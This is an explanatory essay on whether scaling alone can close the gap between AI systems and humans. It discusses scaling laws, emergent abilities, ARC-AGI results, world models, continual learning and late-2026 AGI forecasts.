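Developers have spent years testing the idea that AI systems need only scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computation. The gap between AI systems and people is one of degree if scaling eventually supplies whatever the systems still lack, but one of kind if it can't because some component or process is missing.

### What scaling laws predict

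A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text in its training. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind study:

L = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

- L is the loss. One unit equals about 1.44 of the bits used earlier to measure prediction error.
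- E is the floor, 1.69. Even a perfect predictor would have some error, because people can continue a sentence in many ways.
- N is the number of parameters, or weights, and A is 406.4. This term is the extra error that comes from the network's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data, and B is 410.7. This term is the extra error that comes from limited training.

The table applies the formula to two DeepMind models and to a hypothetical larger one.

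| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%.

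The hypothetical model is ten times Chinchilla's size and trains on ten times as much text, so it needs about 100 times the computation. It typically gives the correct next token a probability of 16.3%, compared with 14.4% for Chinchilla. The floor on loss corresponds to a probability of 18.5%.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's errors grew with the gap between the runs used to fit it and the runs it had to predict. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

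Even an accurate prediction of loss is little help in predicting any one skill, because loss is an average over all text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99%. Its answers have gone from almost always wrong to almost always right, but its loss has fallen by less than 0.0005.

### How steady progress can look sudden

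Ability can also jump on a task with many steps, for example when every step has the same chance of success and a single error ruins the result.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 14 steps |
| 97% | 22% | 23 steps |
| 99% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

If tested only on the 50-step task, a system would look almost incapable at 90% accuracy per step and fairly capable at 99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the lengths in the last column, ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds little to the score on a single-step test, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Time horizons can therefore keep doubling while scores on short tests barely move.

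Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones.

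However, accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because a model was more likely to make new errors when its input already contained some. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict what the next model will do by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

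*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that apparent jumps in ability as models grow come from how the tests are scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the right option highest. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead counted wrong tokens in GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a steady improvement. Using more test questions, they also found that even the small models scored above chance. A short test can miss such low accuracy, because a model that is right 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

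Counting wrong tokens can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit, but it is off by 7,000. Anyone who needs the sum needs it to be exact, so a jump in exact answers is a real change in how useful the model is.

Some jumps also remain when performance is measured in a way that can rise gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, and performance still improved only after loss fell below a certain point. Scoring therefore explains some of the jumps but not all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reaches the same conclusion.

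In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of sudden jumps in ability. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the input. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply. At the same point, the network formed new attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version saved just before the jump, it gained most of the ability.

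Chance played a large part in this. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of chance. Suppose 20% of small models, 60% of medium ones and 95% of large ones learn a skill. The odds improve steadily with size, but a company that trains one model of each size may see the first two fail and the third succeed, which looks like a sudden jump.

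An ability can appear suddenly without being a difference in kind. The attention patterns were missing at first, but the same training that had been running all along produced them. Similarly, Alice, who memorizes routes around her new town, might suddenly form a mental map after learning her 200th route.

Researchers have also wrongly suggested that a model was missing a component it needed for a task. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its design, which lets it read text in only one direction, and proposed a model that reads in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, using about eight times as much training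 computation as GPT-3.

### What broke ARC-AGI-1

The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are the best-known case where scaling failed for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Pretraining grew enormously over the following years, yet according to *ARC-AGI-3*, models without test-time reasoning still did poorly on the puzzles in March 2026.

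Two other methods worked. In the 2024 contest, a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress with test-time reasoning. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026).

On one reading, the older models lacked a component. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Wei and colleagues point out that a problem with many sequential steps may need at least proportionally many layers. If each layer can do one step, a network with 100 layers can't do 300 dependent steps before its first token, however much text it was trained on. Writing down intermediate results lets it reuse the same layers for the next token. Vahdati and colleagues add that tiny systems did well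 with the right method. One with 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's size, solved 45% of the puzzles by repeatedly refining its answer.

On the other reading, developers trained and ran the same networks differently. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, after the same kind of pretraining. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do even four additions in a single turn without writing out its reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. Sometimes even the training stays the same. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that preserved the model's reasoning.

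Both readings fit the facts, but they differ over what counts as "already there". Test-time reasoning was a new process compared with pretraining alone. Performance had stayed low despite a huge increase in training, which the limit on sequential steps could explain, so this was a difference of kind in the strict sense. The gap still closed in only about five years. A difference of kind can therefore be real but short-lived if engineers can add the missing process to existing networks.

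### Whether reasoning depends on domain knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation proposed another difference when it introduced its games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* says that reasoning models can automate a domain if their pretraining covers it well and the domain gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. From this it infers that the models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge, whereas human reasoning "is *not* bound by domain knowledge". Vahdati and colleagues reached a similar conclusion because the 2025 contest winners had needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to score 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

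This contrast makes too strong a claim about humans. In a classic experiment, people pick which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most choose the wrong cards, but most choose correctly when a rule with the same logic is about who is old enough to drink beer.

The half about models soon became doubtful as well. The designers had kept domain knowledge out of the games, so models whose reasoning depended on it should have kept failing, but GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of them six months later. In March, according to The Decoder, Chollet had said that a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. Astra met that condition, though meeting it doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

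A weaker version of the claim could still hold, because OpenAI may have supplied the missing knowledge by training Astra on similar games. Frieder discloses more about how one contest entry was trained. The entry had no weights trained on the test games and no learned strategy for exploring them. One of its submissions did use weights from extra reinforcement learning, so that submission may still have benefited from practice on related tasks. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than one decisive component, which fits a difference of degree between humans and AI systems.

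The condition about exact feedback has held up better. The games do provide it, and models remain weaker on judgment tasks, which don't.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI is missing a necessary component, explicit symbolic world models. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra builds them. He may be right that such models matter, but Astra's symbols are text that the model writes in its notes, and nobody outside OpenAI knows of a separate symbolic component. If ordinary training taught the network to write this text, Marcus was wrong about how engineers would have to build a capable system, even though he was right about what it would do. He acknowledges that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

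### General intelligence as a threshold

The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes general intelligence as a distinct algorithm that a system either has or lacks. The argument starts from the premise that a general system must be able to represent any new environment and must have a planning method that can use any such representation without practice.

A person can work out from the rules of tic-tac-toe, before playing a game, that the center is a good square, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge square on two. An animal that has to taste a fruit to find out whether it is good learns about the fruit and its value together. On the threshold view, a mind without the general planning method could invent a new concept but wouldn't know what to do with it, and adding any number of separate skills wouldn't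 supply that method.

The main objection is that general-purpose representation and planning are old and haven't done much by themselves. Computers have been able to represent anything computable for decades, and programmers have combined them with many planning methods. Most of the improvement has come from better concepts, rules of thumb and models of particular subjects. Accumulated culture may have put humans ahead of other animals in the same way.

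The threshold view predicts that a system that acquired the algorithm should improve at many unrelated tasks at about the same time. The scoring on ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates how much the rise between May and September 2026 looks like a threshold. A model that matches people on the first of six levels and then gets stuck scores 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%, for that game. If it uses three times as many actions as people do, it scores about 0.5%. A model could therefore learn a good deal about the games while its total stayed near zero.

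More importantly, the improvement did not appear on every task. A later version of Astra scored below chance at choosing between research proposals. A supporter of the threshold view could reply that Astra has the algorithm but lacks the content it needs for research. That may be true, but a supporter who says this accepts most of the objection, because content then accounts for the remaining gap.

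### LeCun's case for world models

The Decoder reports that LeCun doesn't think current language models are intelligent. He thinks the missing part is a world model that a system learns by observing the world, much as a small child does. He wants systems to learn from sources such as video and to predict what matters in a scene instead of every detail. To predict what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table, a system needs to represent the fall and the floor but not the exact position of every splinter. He is working on this at his company, AMI Labs.

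One of his arguments is that errors accumulate from token to token, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. Sinha and colleagues start from similar assumptions but reach a more hopeful result, because small gains in accuracy at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. The argument also leaves out that models can detect and correct mistakes.

LeCun's case is stronger for the physical world. Text rarely records how a cup feels as it starts to slip, and more text of the same kind may never supply that information. But the leading models no longer train only on text, and Astra's notes suggest that a language model can form a small world model of an unfamiliar game. Sixteen-color grids with fixed rules are much easier to model than a kitchen, so this result weakens his general claim about language models more than his claim about physical skills.

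### Learning after deployment

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he still saw no real breakthroughs and no ability to learn from experience, The Decoder reports.

The point about breakthroughs is less convincing now. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points and lines. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1970s.

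Learning from experience is the best remaining candidate for a difference in kind between humans and AI systems. However much pretraining a model has had, developers normally fix its weights before releasing it, so whatever it learns while in use has to fit into its input or its notes.

That works for a game but less well for a career. Suppose an agent takes in 100,000 tokens of new material every working day and has room for a million. After two weeks, it has to start replacing its records with summaries. Notes preserve facts well, such as which supplier delivers late. They are worse at preserving skills, such as playing the violin, which is hard to learn from a book.

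Test-time training is a simple form of the missing process, since it already changes a network's weights for each puzzle. Using it for months is harder because new training can damage old skills. A company that serves millions of users would also have to decide whose experience should change the model, and keep checking that the changed model was still safe. Better notes may make much of this unnecessary, as the contest entries suggest. If they don't, the gap is one of kind in the same sense as the gap on ARC-AGI-1, and it might close the same way.

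### The case that more of the same suffices

Failed predictions about AI's limits support the case for further scaling. Progress on Word in Context did not require a new model design, and ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for only six months. Cotra reports that in January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, she considered that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was up to 27 hours, close to her first forecast, although it came from newer and harder tasks. Progress was fast, but her revision also shows how easily a few striking results can make a forecast too high.

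Cotra also argues that a year-long project usually consists of smaller jobs, whereas an hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people. If most large projects can be divided this way, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could do projects of any length, with some agents assigning the work and others carrying it out.

She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Two months is about 330 working hours, or 12 times METR's November figure. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would reach that length in about 13 months. But those horizons are for a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers, and deciding how to divide a project partly takes judgment.

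Scaling also requires more training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on about 216 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many as Chinchilla used. Developers can generate some of this data, but this is easiest when a program can check it.

The claim that "more of the same" will close the gap also needs a fixed definition. The useful definition covers pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time reasoning and better harnesses. The claim is then that judgment and long-term learning will improve without a new process, which the next few years of results can test. Results on ARC-AGI-1 already refuted the claim for pretraining alone, and including every method that developers may add later would make it impossible to refute.

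### The 2025 survey and the 2026 forecasts

In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report from a leading AI research society, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Prominent forecasts from late 2026 sound much more confident about AGI. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. In May, according to The Decoder, he had said it was possible within five. His DeepMind co-founder held a similar view, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026).

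The survey and the forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the survey was about whether one method would be enough, while the forecasts are about when AGI will arrive by any method. Suppose a researcher gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2030 and, if it falls short, a 50% chance that someone will add the missing process in time. She belongs with the survey's 76%, but her overall estimate for AGI by 2030 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

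The survey also came out before most of the results described here, so some respondents may have changed their minds. Hassabis and Legg know about unreleased work, but they also help run a company that benefits when people expect rapid progress. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a lower standard than Hassabis's definition, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hassabis has proposed testing for this by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.
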